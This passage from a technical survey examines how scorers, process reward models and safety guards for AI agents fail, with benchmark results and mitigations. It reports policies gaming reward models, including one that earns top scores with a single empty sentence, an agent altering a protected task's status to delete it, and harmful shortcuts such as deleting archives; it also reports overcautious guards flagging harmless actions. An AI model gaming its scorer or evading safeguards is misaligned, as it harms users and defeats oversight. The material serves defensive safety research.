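$$\pi'(a \mid h) \propto \pi(a \mid h)\, e^{f(h,a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the old policy proposes a harmful action 1% of the time, the scorer wrongly gives that action a score of 1, and every other action scores 0.5. With $\beta = 0.25$, the new policy proposes the harmful action 6.9% of the time. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, it does so 60% of the time. If the agent takes the highest-scoring of eight candidates, its chance of carrying out the harmful action rises from 7.7% before training to 44% with $\beta = 0.25$ and to over 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$.

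Retraining the scorer on the new policy's attempts can correct such errors. In Choudhury's experiments, the success rate levelled off in each round as the policy began to exploit the scorer, but retraining allowed it to rise from 73.9% to 85.8% in the next round. Retraining works only if the labels reveal the mistake. Deleting "archive" would pass the test for free space in every round, so that action would keep its high score.

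*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) described over-optimisation systematically. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that performance on the real goal eventually declines, and that a larger reward model delays the decline but does not prevent it.

Tiwari and colleagues looked for the same effect with process reward models for mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition, using a PRM's score as the only reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

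To find out what the first PRM was rewarding, they rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 once the solutions had been rephrased. The share of the gain that came from style was therefore

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it isn't evidence of better mathematics, because accuracy on the training problems barely changed. The policy was very small for such hard problems, so accuracy may have had little room to rise under any reward. The experiment shows that scores can rise sharply with almost no improvement in the answers, but not how much a good reward would have helped.

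With the Qwen PRM, the policy learned to write a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This PRM looks for the first wrong step, and a solution that contains no mathematics has no wrong steps. An agent could similarly exploit a scorer that only penalises mistakes, for instance by listing the same folder repeatedly.

Ordinary tests can miss this weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased existing solutions, the scores from the Qwen PRM and a larger Skywork model mostly changed by less than 0.1, which suggests that neither is very sensitive to style. Yet training against the smaller Skywork model led to a style that the smaller model strongly overrated. Model size may explain part of the difference, but training also produces ways of writing that a fixed test doesn't include.

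### Which errors a policy learns to exploit

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the error rate matters less than whether a policy can learn to trigger the errors. In one study they review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, researchers deliberately made a checker accept answers containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the flawed checker accepted such answers only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

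Wrong approvals also tend to do more damage than wrong rejections. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares four flawed checkers and finds that the same increase in the rate of selection errors did 2.3 times as much damage when the checker was too lenient as when it was too strict. The experiments used 4-billion-parameter models that explained rule-based decisions. If the result extends to agents, it is a problem for developers who use general models as scorers, because those models often lean towards approval.

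People can also manipulate a scorer deliberately, but a policy can learn to exploit one without anyone intending it.

### Over-optimisation in agents

Gupta and Joshi surveyed the literature up to September 2026 and found no studies that trained agents against flawed checkers. But two experiments outside their review show agents over-optimising a process reward. In one, by Choudhury, an agent's success in a text game fell by 12 points while its process reward kept rising.

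The other comes from Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, who trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The agent inspects film clips with software tools and then submits a selection of shots or an edited video. A second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn. For a turn $t$, training used

$$A_t = A^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_t^{\text{process}}$$

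where the first term compares the attempt's final result with other attempts at the same task, and the second compares the turn's score with theirs. The weight $\lambda$ was 0 when only the outcome counted and 0.5 when the process reward was added. In a third version, it started at 0.5 and fell to 0 between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

| Training | Result on new tasks (0 to 1) | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
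|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and process | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Process reward phased out | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

When the process reward had a constant weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the quality of the results fell. The judge model rewarded looking at the footage and checking the work, which are useful in moderation. The trained agent made three times as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes alone, and it often reached the limit before submitting anything. On shot selection, it scored 0.482, down from 0.657 before training.

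The step scores were still useful. On the longest tasks, which involve sound and transitions, outcome training reached 0.201, training with the constant process reward reached 0.239, and phasing that reward out during training reached 0.293. A scorer can therefore help early in training but become a bad guide once the policy has learned to produce whatever gets high scores.

In this experiment, the scoring model judged each turn after the tool had responded. A scorer that judges actions beforehand has less information, so it would probably be easier to exploit, but neither experiment tested this or measured harm. The trailer agent mostly failed by never finishing, which wastes time but damages nothing. If a scorer overrates quick results, training could instead make an agent more likely to delete "archive".

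### From a missing example to a permanent loss

This invented case shows how one gap in the training data can affect several scores in a row. A user asks an agent to put all the team's monthly reports into one folder named "reports". The reports are in two folders, "2024" and "2025", and each contains twelve files named "january" to "december".

Most of the storage tools in the scorer's training data ask for confirmation before one file replaces another, but this drive replaces the old file without warning. None of the thousands of moves in the training data involved two files with the same name on a drive like this one.

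1. The policy proposes moving everything at once, or comparing the file names first. The scorer gives the move 0.88 and the comparison 0.61, because in its training examples moves like this one worked.
2. The agent moves the files. The reports from 2025 replace those from 2024, so only twelve are left. The drive returns the message "24 files moved".
3. The policy now proposes deleting the two empty folders, or counting the files in "reports". The scorer gives the deletion 0.92 and the count 0.34, because after a successful move a count usually wastes a turn.
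4. The agent deletes the folders. The drive had kept a hidden history of each one, from which the team could have restored the lost reports. Deleting the folders erases that history too.
5. The policy proposes telling the user that the task is finished, and the scorer gives this 0.96.

The scores in steps 3 and 5 would be reasonable if the move had worked. But in the training data, a success message always meant that all the files had arrived, so the scorer had no examples of the situation that the first error created. That error could be undone until the second made it permanent. Drawing more candidates in step 3 would not help, because the scorer has learned to rate the deletion above a check.

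A small calculation shows how much such situations can add to the total. Suppose a scorer makes a mistake on 2% of turns in familiar situations and on 30% in unfamiliar ones. After each turn there is a 1% chance that the agent enters an unfamiliar situation, and it then stays in one. Over 20 turns, the agent spends an average of 18.2 turns in familiar situations and 1.8 in unfamiliar ones. The expected number of mistakes is

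$$18.2 \times 0.02 + 1.8 \times 0.30 \approx 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90$$

About 60% of the mistakes therefore happen in the 9% of turns spent in unfamiliar situations. If the agent had stayed in familiar situations, the expected number of mistakes would have been 0.4.

Bu and colleagues give two likely reasons why a task becomes harder to rescue the longer an agent continues after a mistake: the computer is further from the state the task requires, and the history of steps taken since the mistake misleads the agent that takes over. Qwen3-VL-Plus, the best in their comparison at noticing that something had gone wrong, did so in 65.4% of cases. The same history could also mislead a scorer that reads it, though they did not test this.

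## Scoring actions for harm as well as progress

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear the YouTube history from a web browser that also keeps a record of other sites. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, use this task to test whether agents leave alone what the user didn't ask them to delete. The quickest way to finish is to clear the whole history, which would pass any success test that only checks whether the YouTube entries are gone. A progress score therefore tends to favour it. The candidates might look like this, with a second score for the harm each action is expected to do. (The scores are invented.)

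| Candidate action | Progress | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole browsing history | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Search the history for "youtube" and select the results | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Open a help page about browser history | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The incentive to take shortcuts is especially strong when a safeguard blocks the agent's goal. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was deleting tasks from a list and tried to change a protected task's status so that it could delete that task too. A scorer that measures only progress would rate this change highly because it brings the agent closer to its goal.

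### Three ways to use a harm estimate

Let $f(h, a)$ be the progress score and $g(h, a)$ the estimated harm, both between 0 and 1. A developer could define $g$ as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, so that a small risk of losing the team's contracts counts for more than a large risk of a wasted click.

The simplest design subtracts a penalty for harm from the progress score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[f(h, a) - \lambda\, g(h, a)\right]$$

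Wan and colleagues start from a formula of this kind, with $\lambda = 1$. In the example, the three candidates then score 0.32, 0.65 and 0.19, so the agent searches for the YouTube entries. If the harm estimate for clearing the whole history is wrongly 0.10 instead of 0.60, that action scores 0.82 and the agent chooses it. Overestimating the harm of the search can lead to the same result. If that estimate is wrongly 0.40 instead of 0.05, the search scores 0.30, below the 0.32 for clearing the whole history, so the agent again clears it.

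A larger $\lambda$ protects against some underestimates. With $\lambda = 5$, the agent chooses the search even if the estimate for clearing everything is only 0.10. But once $\lambda$ exceeds 12.5, the agent opens the help page instead, because the penalty for a slight risk outweighs all the progress the search would make.

A developer can instead forbid every action whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and rank the rest by progress:

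$$a^* = \arg\max_{a:\ g(h, a) \le \tau} f(h, a)$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, the agent again chooses the search. Overestimating the search's harm now only reduces progress, since the agent chooses the help page instead and clearing everything stays forbidden. If no candidate passes, the agent has to stop or ask. Underestimating harm is more dangerous here, because the agent ignores harm once an action has passed. If its harm is estimated at 0.10, clearing everything passes, and the agent chooses it because it has the highest progress score.

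Ranking the approved actions by progress can therefore restore much of the risk that the filter removed. In the earlier calculation, where 5% of proposals were harmful and the guard approved 10% of those, an agent that carried out the first approved action did harm 0.58% of the time. If the agent instead draws eight candidates, filters them and takes the one that scores highest on progress, the risk rises to $1 - (1 - 0.005)^8 \approx 3.9\%$, assuming harmful shortcuts always score highest. With 64 candidates, it is 27%.

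The third design uses a separate guard model that reviews the chosen action and approves it, blocks it, or returns it with an objection $m$. The policy then proposes a revised action

$$a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h, a, m)$$

In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's version, a rejected agent gets two more tries before the attempt ends. This can work better than sampling again without feedback, because the guard's objection may change what the policy proposes. The agent carries out any action the guard wrongly approves, and if the guard wrongly objects to a good action, the agent may replace it with something worse or run out of tries. A policy that keeps proposing variants of the same harmful action also has three chances to get one approved. If the guard misses each variant 10% of the time, independently, the probability that one gets through is $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$.

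### Guards tested outside a running agent

OSGuard is a benchmark that tests guards on 324 single actions from agents operating a desktop computer. The guard receives the user's request, the screen before the action and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. People given the same information labelled 80 actions allowed, 116 unrelated and 128 unsafe. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also mention WebGuard (2025), which tests whether models can predict the risk of actions on websites.

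Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a 4-billion-parameter guard for tool calls. For the training data, a program generates an attempt in which one step is unsafe. It then keeps everything before that step and generates two safe continuations, one that refuses the risky action and one that finishes the task another way. A fourth attempt uses the same tools harmlessly, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself. This method avoids a weakness of the expert pairs described earlier, which don't show whether a rejected action was harmful or merely slow.

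DreamGuard, by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, follows how risk builds up over an attempt. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to that folder. Each action looks routine, but together they publish the file. DreamGuard keeps a compact summary of the attempt and predicts how the proposed action would change it. From the prediction, it estimates the risk $g_{\text{now}}$ that the action does harm at once, and a combined risk $S$ that also covers where the attempt is heading. Its decision is

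$$d = \begin{cases} \text{block} & \text{if } g_{\text{now}} \ge \lambda_{\text{block}} \\ \text{hold} & \text{otherwise, if } S \ge \lambda_{\text{hold}} \\ \text{pass} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A hold interrupts the agent when the evidence is weaker or has built up over several steps. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using safe attempts, to limit false alarms. A decision takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for guards that reason in text.

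*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for 41 causes of harm by household robots, such as wiping a hot stove burner. It then changes the properties of objects in simulated homes so that the same kind of action is safe in one case and unsafe in another. The test contains 500 safe and 500 unsafe actions, each with a text description of the scene.

The table shows how often guards made each kind of mistake. OSGuard's rates are calculated from the published scores and label counts, with both "unrelated" and "unsafe" counted as blocking an action.

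| Guard | Test | What it judges | False approvals | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | OSGuard | Single actions | 12–14% | 4% |
| StepGuard | Zheng and colleagues' safety tests | Labelled cases | 13.6% | 21.6% |
| DreamGuard | SafetyDrift | Whole attempts | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| DreamGuard | ASSE-Security | Whole attempts | 22.8% | 9.8% |
| DreamGuard | AgentDojo | Whole attempts | 23.1% | 29.4% |
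| Gemini 3 Pro | CAPSafe | Single actions | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | CAPSafe | Single actions | 8.2% | 6.6% |

Gemini's OSGuard result is better than its 79.9% overall accuracy suggests. It failed to label 39 of the 128 unsafe actions as unsafe, but it labeled more than half of those 39 as unrelated, which would also have blocked them. It would have let through 15 to 18 unsafe actions and blocked 3 of the 80 allowed ones.

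However, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan used the same Gemini model to propose 217 of the 324 actions, and a model may easily recognise its own unsafe proposals. Another 58 actions come from runs of a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks like the YouTube one, where a harmful shortcut leads to the user's goal. Gemini labelled only half of these correctly, and GPT-5.1 labelled 57% correctly. Harmful shortcuts seem to be hard for guards too, perhaps because a shortcut resembles ordinary progress.

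Guards also do worse on cases their developers didn't have in mind. DeAction, a guard from an earlier project, reached 84% accuracy on its developers' test. With the same underlying model, it reached 58% on OSGuard and flagged only 21% of the unsafe actions. DreamGuard was trained on SafetyDrift, and with the thresholds set there, its false-alarm rate rose from 3.7% on that test to 29.4% on AgentDojo. The SafetyDrift result is also less certain than it looks, because the percentages fit a test with only 27 unsafe and 27 safe attempts, which would mean one false alarm and one missed unsafe attempt.

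DreamGuard's rates also can't be compared directly with those for single actions, because they are calculated over whole attempts. An unsafe attempt counts as caught if the guard raises an alarm at any step, even after the damage. A safe attempt counts as a false alarm if any step triggers the guard, which makes false alarms more likely in longer attempts. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful step in 34.8% of unsafe attempts. That figure excludes alarms on the harmful step itself, which would also have been in time.

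The guards that Zheng and colleagues compared differed widely in how strict they were. AgentDoG, another 4-billion-parameter guard, caught 98.8% of the unsafe cases but accepted only 26.5% of the safe ones. An untrained Qwen3 model of the same size accepted 98.9% of the safe cases but caught only 22.2% of the unsafe ones. After learning from examples, StepGuard accepted 69.3% of safe cases and caught 91.1% of unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning that gave more weight to whichever kind of case StepGuard judged less accurately. This raised the share of safe cases it accepted to 78.4% but lowered the share of unsafe cases it caught to 86.4%.

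Judging physical danger from photographs is much harder than judging it from CAPSafe's complete descriptions. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained two small guards to judge from a photo whether a proposed action is risky. For example, a guard should flag watering a plant above a power strip but allow moving the power strip away. On 329 real photos, the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 58.4% of the time, and the larger EMBGuard model 54.3%. On a smaller, balanced sample, people were right 85.6% of the time and both EMBGuard models 50.5%, about what guessing would give. The guards are competitive with commercial models, as Choi and colleagues say, but none of these models would be reliable on such photos.

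Gemini 2.5 Pro's main weakness was false alarms. It called 83.3% of the harmless scenes risky. When Choi and colleagues had it judge the steps of safe plans in a household simulator, it flagged 88.2% of the risky steps, but only 22.2% of its warnings were correct, so a robot that obeyed it would refuse many harmless actions.

### Why a useless guard can look accurate

In OSGuard, 40% of the actions are unsafe, but the share should be far lower in ordinary use. That makes accuracy a misleading measure, as it is for other rare errors. In the test, Gemini raised 3 false alarms in 80 allowed actions and gave about 16 false approvals in 128 unsafe ones. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 actions were unsafe, the guard would stop about 9 of the 10 and wrongly block about 37 of the 990 safe ones. It would be right about 96% of the time, whereas approving everything would be right 99% of the time but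 stop none of the unsafe actions.

Zheng and colleagues got a similar result when they tested Qwen3Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, on a set of actions called TS-Bench-Dojo. It judged about 71% of the actions correctly, but its F1 score for unsafe actions was 0.0. It caught practically none of the unsafe actions, so almost all its correct judgments were of safe ones.

Conversely, a high share of harm caught can mislead if the guard also flags many safe actions. When Lin and colleagues left out an early stage of DreamGuard's training, the guard caught every unsafe attempt on ASSE-Security but also flagged 92% of the safe ones.

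### Recognising a risk and avoiding it

A guard is useful only if it detects risky actions that the policy would otherwise take. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* that language models often identify such risks when asked separately. They collected 328 attempts in which agents had done something risky with simulated tools, and turned each into three tests.

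In the knowledge test, a model reads a short description of an agent's action and judges whether the action is risky. In one example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. In the identification test, the model makes the same judgment from the record of the agent's attempt. In the execution test, it takes over the attempt just before the risky action and continues the task. It passes only if another language model gives its actions the top safety score.

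On average, the nine models recognised 78.2% of the risks in the records but acted safely in only 13.3% of the cases. Tang and colleagues then added a checker, the same model in a separate role. Before each action, it wrote an abstract description of the situation, judged the proposed action and returned objections to the agent. The table shows four of the models. The last two columns give results on the execution test, one with safety instructions in the agent's prompt and the other with the checker.

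| Model | Knows the risk | Identifies it in the record | Acts safely | With safety instructions | With the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

Across the eight models tested, the checker raised the share of safe behaviour by 55 percentage points compared with no safety measures, and by 24 points compared with safety instructions. Most of the gain for GPT-4o mini came from a single round of objections. The abstract description helped the checker identify the main problem. When an agent was about to share financial data, the checker with the description objected that the user hadn't agreed to send sensitive information. Without the description, it flagged the date range instead.

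These gains didn't make the agents much less helpful. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 1.52 with safety instructions to 1.45 with the checker, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 0.79 to 1.12.

The gap between recognising and avoiding risks is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The first two tests contain only risky cases, so they don't measure false alarms, and a model that called everything risky would score 100% on both. The execution cases were situations where agents had already gone wrong, so models would probably act safely more often on ordinary tasks. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Tang and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in more capable models, but they compared only nine models.

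In a newer example from CAPSafe, Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of unsafe single actions but safely completed only 78.2% of household tasks when it had to plan them in full. The other eight models safely completed less than 65%. Each scene contained about 12 potential hazards. If Gemini had avoided each one independently with probability 0.992, about 91% of its plans would have been free of hazards. The gap between 91% and 78.2% includes tasks that Gemini failed for other reasons, so not all of it can come from planning actions that the model could identify as unsafe.

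### Guards inside a running agent

For full tasks, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan made 45 harder versions of 40 computer tasks that a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could already complete. Each version kept the user's request but added something the agent could damage, and always left a safe way to finish. Programs then checked the files, permissions and settings.

| Outcome | Without a guard | With Gemini 3 Pro Preview as guard |
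|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 28 | 28 |
| Finished, but did damage | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after repeated objections | – | 2 |

Gemini was the best guard in the test of single actions, but in this experiment it changed only three outcomes. It made one harmful run safe, stopped another harmful run, and stopped a run that had been safe without the guard. Two runs of the same agent can differ by that much anyway, so the experiment doesn't show a clear benefit. The agent had the most trouble with tasks where it could overwrite or delete something, and those mistakes are also the hardest to undo.

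StepGuard did much better inside agents, but mostly against a different danger, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. With StepGuard checking each tool call, 1.2% of these attacks succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark and 9.3% on the AgentDyn benchmark. That is 77.3% fewer on average than without a guard, and the agent's success on its proper tasks fell by only 2.8 points.

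An injected instruction usually has nothing to do with the user's request, so a guard can detect it by comparing the action with the task. But clearing the whole browsing history carries out the request, so the guard has to identify what else the action would delete. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, although the guards and agents also differed. A developer who has tested a guard only against attacks knows little about how it handles harmful shortcuts.

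False alarms matter more inside an agent because each one can derail a task. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the training that rebalanced StepGuard's errors raised task success by 5.4 percentage points on AgentDojo, to 90.7%, and by 6.7 points on AgentDyn, to 66.7%. The attack success rate rose by only 0.3 points on each. On AgentHarm, which includes malicious user requests, StepGuard lowered the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

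Lin and colleagues tested DreamGuard with a GPT-5.1 agent and reported a safety rate of 72.9%, while the agent kept 90.4% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. This was the best combination among the guards they compared, but DreamGuard still failed to prevent harm in more than a quarter of the unsafe cases.

When a guard returns an action for revision, both its verdict and its reason have to be right. Choi and colleagues gave three models the outputs of different guards at risky steps and checked whether the models chose the same precaution as people had. The models did so 90.4% of the time when the guard had correctly named both the kind of risk and its source, 58.6% when it had the source wrong, and 28.4% when it had both wrong. For example, if a guard calls a kettle on a wet surface a slipping hazard, the robot may address the slipping risk and leave the electrical one in place.

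### Choosing the safest candidate

A developer could also let the agent rank candidate actions by safety alone. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this as a baseline for simulated household robots. At each step, a Qwen3-VL-32B model proposed two actions. The simulator carried out each one and then returned to the earlier state, and the same model rated the safety of both results from 0 to 1. The robot then took the action with the higher rating.

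The robot completed 21 of 32 tasks without this lookahead, one of them safely, and 7 with it, none safely. On two larger sets of tasks with unfamiliar objects, task success also fell, from 89.9% to 24.4% and from 80.3% to 13.3%, while the share of tasks completed safely barely changed.

Lee and colleagues don't analyse why the lookahead did so badly, but its design suggests two reasons. First, the rating covers only safety, so an action that achieves nothing can beat one that moves the task forward. Second, many hazards don't show after a single step. Most of the benchmark's safety rules, such as not leaving a tap running, apply to the final state, and the robot has to take an extra action to satisfy them. The lookahead can't select that action unless it is one of the two candidates.

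Another baseline had the same model review each proposal and send unsafe ones back. It raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 3.1% to 7.1%, a far smaller gain than Tang and colleagues found with a similar design. Lee and colleagues measured safety with fixed rules in a simulator, whereas Tang and colleagues used a language model, which may miss some of the same risks as the checker. But the tasks and models also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which result is more typical.

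Lee and colleagues got better results by changing the policy itself. When the robot did something unsafe, they returned the simulator to the step responsible, had another model explain the problem, and let the policy propose a safe alternative. They then trained the policy to prefer the safe action over the unsafe one at that step. Without a scorer, the trained policy completed 19 of the 32 tasks, 9 of them safely. Most tasks were still unfinished or unsafe, so adding a guard to the trained policy might have helped, but they didn't test this.

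### Filtering candidates against written rules

Wan and colleagues' method, LCO, compares actions on progress as well as harm. Before the task begins, the model writes three to five specific rules, such as "do not delete protected files". It then samples several candidate actions, combines the best and rewrites the worst. GPT-4o picks the one that best balances usefulness and safety, or halts the agent if every candidate breaks the rules. The method starts from the formula with a penalty, but in practice a language model makes the trade-off by judgement, and actions that break the rules are banned.

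In simulated tool-use tasks, LCO lowered the share of unsafe behaviour from 31.7% to 7.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 22.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4. Average helpfulness stayed the same for GPT-3.5 and dropped slightly for GPT-4, from 7.57 to 7.28. Varying the number of initial candidates in a further experiment showed where the safety gain came from.

| Initial candidates | Unsafe behaviour | Helpfulness | Model calls per task |
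|---|---|---|---|
| No LCO | 18.8% | 6.71 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 8.6% | 6.36 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 4.3% | 6.52 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 4.3% | 6.73 | 34.5 |

Most of the improvement appeared with only one initial candidate, so the rules and the option to halt probably contributed more than choosing among several candidates. The percentages are consistent with about 70 tasks per row. If that is right, unsafe tasks fell from six to three when the number of candidates rose from one to three, which could be chance. Using three candidates also tripled the number of calls.

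Wan and colleagues also tested the two parts of LCO separately. With GPT-4, unsafe behaviour occurred in 2.1% of tasks when the model only wrote rules, 2.8% when it only generated and filtered candidates, and 0.7% when it did both. But the full method's rate with GPT-4 was 7.0% in the main comparison. The two results for the full method differ by 6.3 percentage points, while the results for the separate parts differ by only 0.7, so the experiment can't show which part matters more. GPT-4 also classified the behaviour as safe or unsafe, after the closely related GPT-4o had chosen the actions. A harmful action that both models miss would pass the filter and be counted as safe.

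## Limiting the damage of a wrong score

Every scorer tested so far sometimes approves harmful actions, so a developer also has to limit what a wrong score can do. An agent can discount doubtful scores, consult several scorers, or have a checker gather evidence before acting. The developer can also restrict which actions a score alone can trigger. (Numbers without a source are invented.)

### Discounting doubtful scores

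If a developer trains several scorers, the spread of their scores is a rough measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes such ensembles as the most common way to estimate how uncertain a reward model is. Let $\mu(h, a)$ be the mean score of an action and $s(h, a)$ the standard deviation. The agent then takes the action with the highest

$$\mu(h, a) - k\, s(h, a)$$

where a larger $k$ makes it more cautious. Suppose four scorers rate the candidates on the shared drive.

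| Candidate action | Four scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Score with $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "archive" | 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| List the contents of "archive" | 0.78, 0.76, 0.74, 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| List the top level again | 0.24, 0.22, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The deletion ranks first by mean score. With any $k$ above about 0.24, the agent lists the folder's contents instead. But if the one scorer that gave the deletion 0.40 had also given it 0.92, the standard deviation would be close to zero and the agent would delete the folder. Like the confidence scores for tool calls, this score also penalizes good actions that are merely unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a score of this kind and also measures disagreement among three simulated annotators, which can show that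 the goal itself is ambiguous.

A scorer can also be wrong because it learned from a different policy. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy whose rollouts produced the training labels and $\pi_2$ the policy now proposing steps. Then

$$f - Q^{\pi_2} = \left[f - Q^{\pi_1}\right] + \left[Q^{\pi_1} - Q^{\pi_2}\right]$$

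Suppose a scorer gives 0.85 to a step. The strong policy that labelled its training data succeeds from that step 80% of the time, but the weaker policy in use succeeds only 55% of the time. The score is therefore 0.30 too high for the policy in use. Imperfect training accounts for 0.05 of this error, and the difference between the two policies accounts for the other 0.25.

The paper's method, BayesianPRM, addresses both parts. One language model feeds several small output components, each of which gives its own score. A second network learns how much weight to give each component on a given problem, using labelled examples that the components were not trained on. The method then multiplies each component's weight by $e^{-r_m/\beta}$, where $r_m$ is its score, so that lower scores count for more. With equal starting weights, $\beta = 0.5$ and scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the result is 0.60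 instead of the plain mean of 0.70. If all three components give 0.9, the result stays at 0.9.

Qiao and colleagues tested BayesianPRM on questions that combine images and text. Compared with an ordinary PRM, it reduced the average squared error of the scores by 17% and a measure of overestimation by 24%. The gain in choosing answers was smaller. When each model chose from 16 answers, BayesianPRM's choice was right 56.5% of the time and the ordinary PRM's 55.0%, compared with 51.8% for a single answer. This may be partly because lowering all scores together doesn't change their order. As with Smith and Winkler's adjustment, the benefit should be larger when an agent compares scores with a threshold, but the experiments didn't test agents or harmful actions.

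### Discarding fewer branches

Tree search is especially vulnerable to a score that is too low, because it may never return to a discarded branch. Tree search usually keeps a fixed number of branches. *PAC-CF* instead discards a candidate only if its score is more than a threshold $\tau$ below the highest score at that point. In the paper's example, a search has to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. The scorer scores three possible first steps at 82, 80 and 76, and only the third can lead to a solution. Keeping the top two would discard that step, but any $\tau$ of at least 6 would keep it.

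The developer sets $\tau$ by running the ordinary search on calibration tasks and then using a reliable test to find out which candidates led to a solution. At each point where at least one did, the program measures how far the best such candidate scored below the leader. The largest of these gaps becomes the task's value $C$. For $n$ tasks and a target coverage $Q$, the threshold is the value with rank

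$$\lceil (n+1)Q \rceil$$

when the $n$ values are in ascending order. With 99 tasks and $Q = 95\%$, this is the 95th smallest value.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If a new task comes from the same source as the calibration tasks, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it is no larger than $\tau$ at least 95% of the time. In those cases, the rule keeps at least one workable candidate at every point of the original search that had one.

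This guarantee covers only the path the search would have taken without the new rule, and pruning differently can lead the search elsewhere. A new scorer, search method or subject requires a new calibration, and calibration needs a test that can recognise workable branches. Most importantly for safety, the guarantee protects good candidates from being lost but doesn't remove harmful ones, so a generous threshold would also keep the deletion of "archive".

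Averaged over five search methods on number puzzles, block-stacking plans and the GTA tool tasks, PAC-CF needed 6% to 9% fewer model requests. Average performance rose by 1.1 points with a budget of 100 requests per task and by 0.8 points with 200, with no clear change at 300 or 500. On the number puzzles, performance fell by one to two points. With pruning and a budget of 100 requests, the searches kept a workable path in 97.5% of the number puzzles and 99.8% of the block tasks. Using a different model as scorer still saved requests but didn't improve performance.

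### Several scorers with the same blind spots

Calling one scorer repeatedly doesn't remove its systematic errors, as the earlier example of majority votes showed. *PAC-CF* tested this on 24 route-planning problems of 50 cities each, focusing on points where the best next city wasn't the nearest. Averaging 16 scores instead of using one brought the best city's score closer to the highest-scoring city's, but the best city's average rank stayed at 5.11. Keeping only the top four candidates discarded the best city 64% of the time.

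Different scorers help more, but only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose each of $J$ scorers has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average correlation between two scorers' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the mean score's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Averaging $J$ scorers whose errors have pairwise correlation $\rho$ gives the same error variance as averaging $J/(1 + (J-1)\rho)$ independent scorers. Suppose each scorer's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, and an agent chooses among eight equally good actions. A single scorer overrates the winner by 0.14 on average, as calculated earlier. Averaging five independent scorers reduces this to 0.06, but averaging five scorers with a correlation of 0.5 reduces it only to 0.11.

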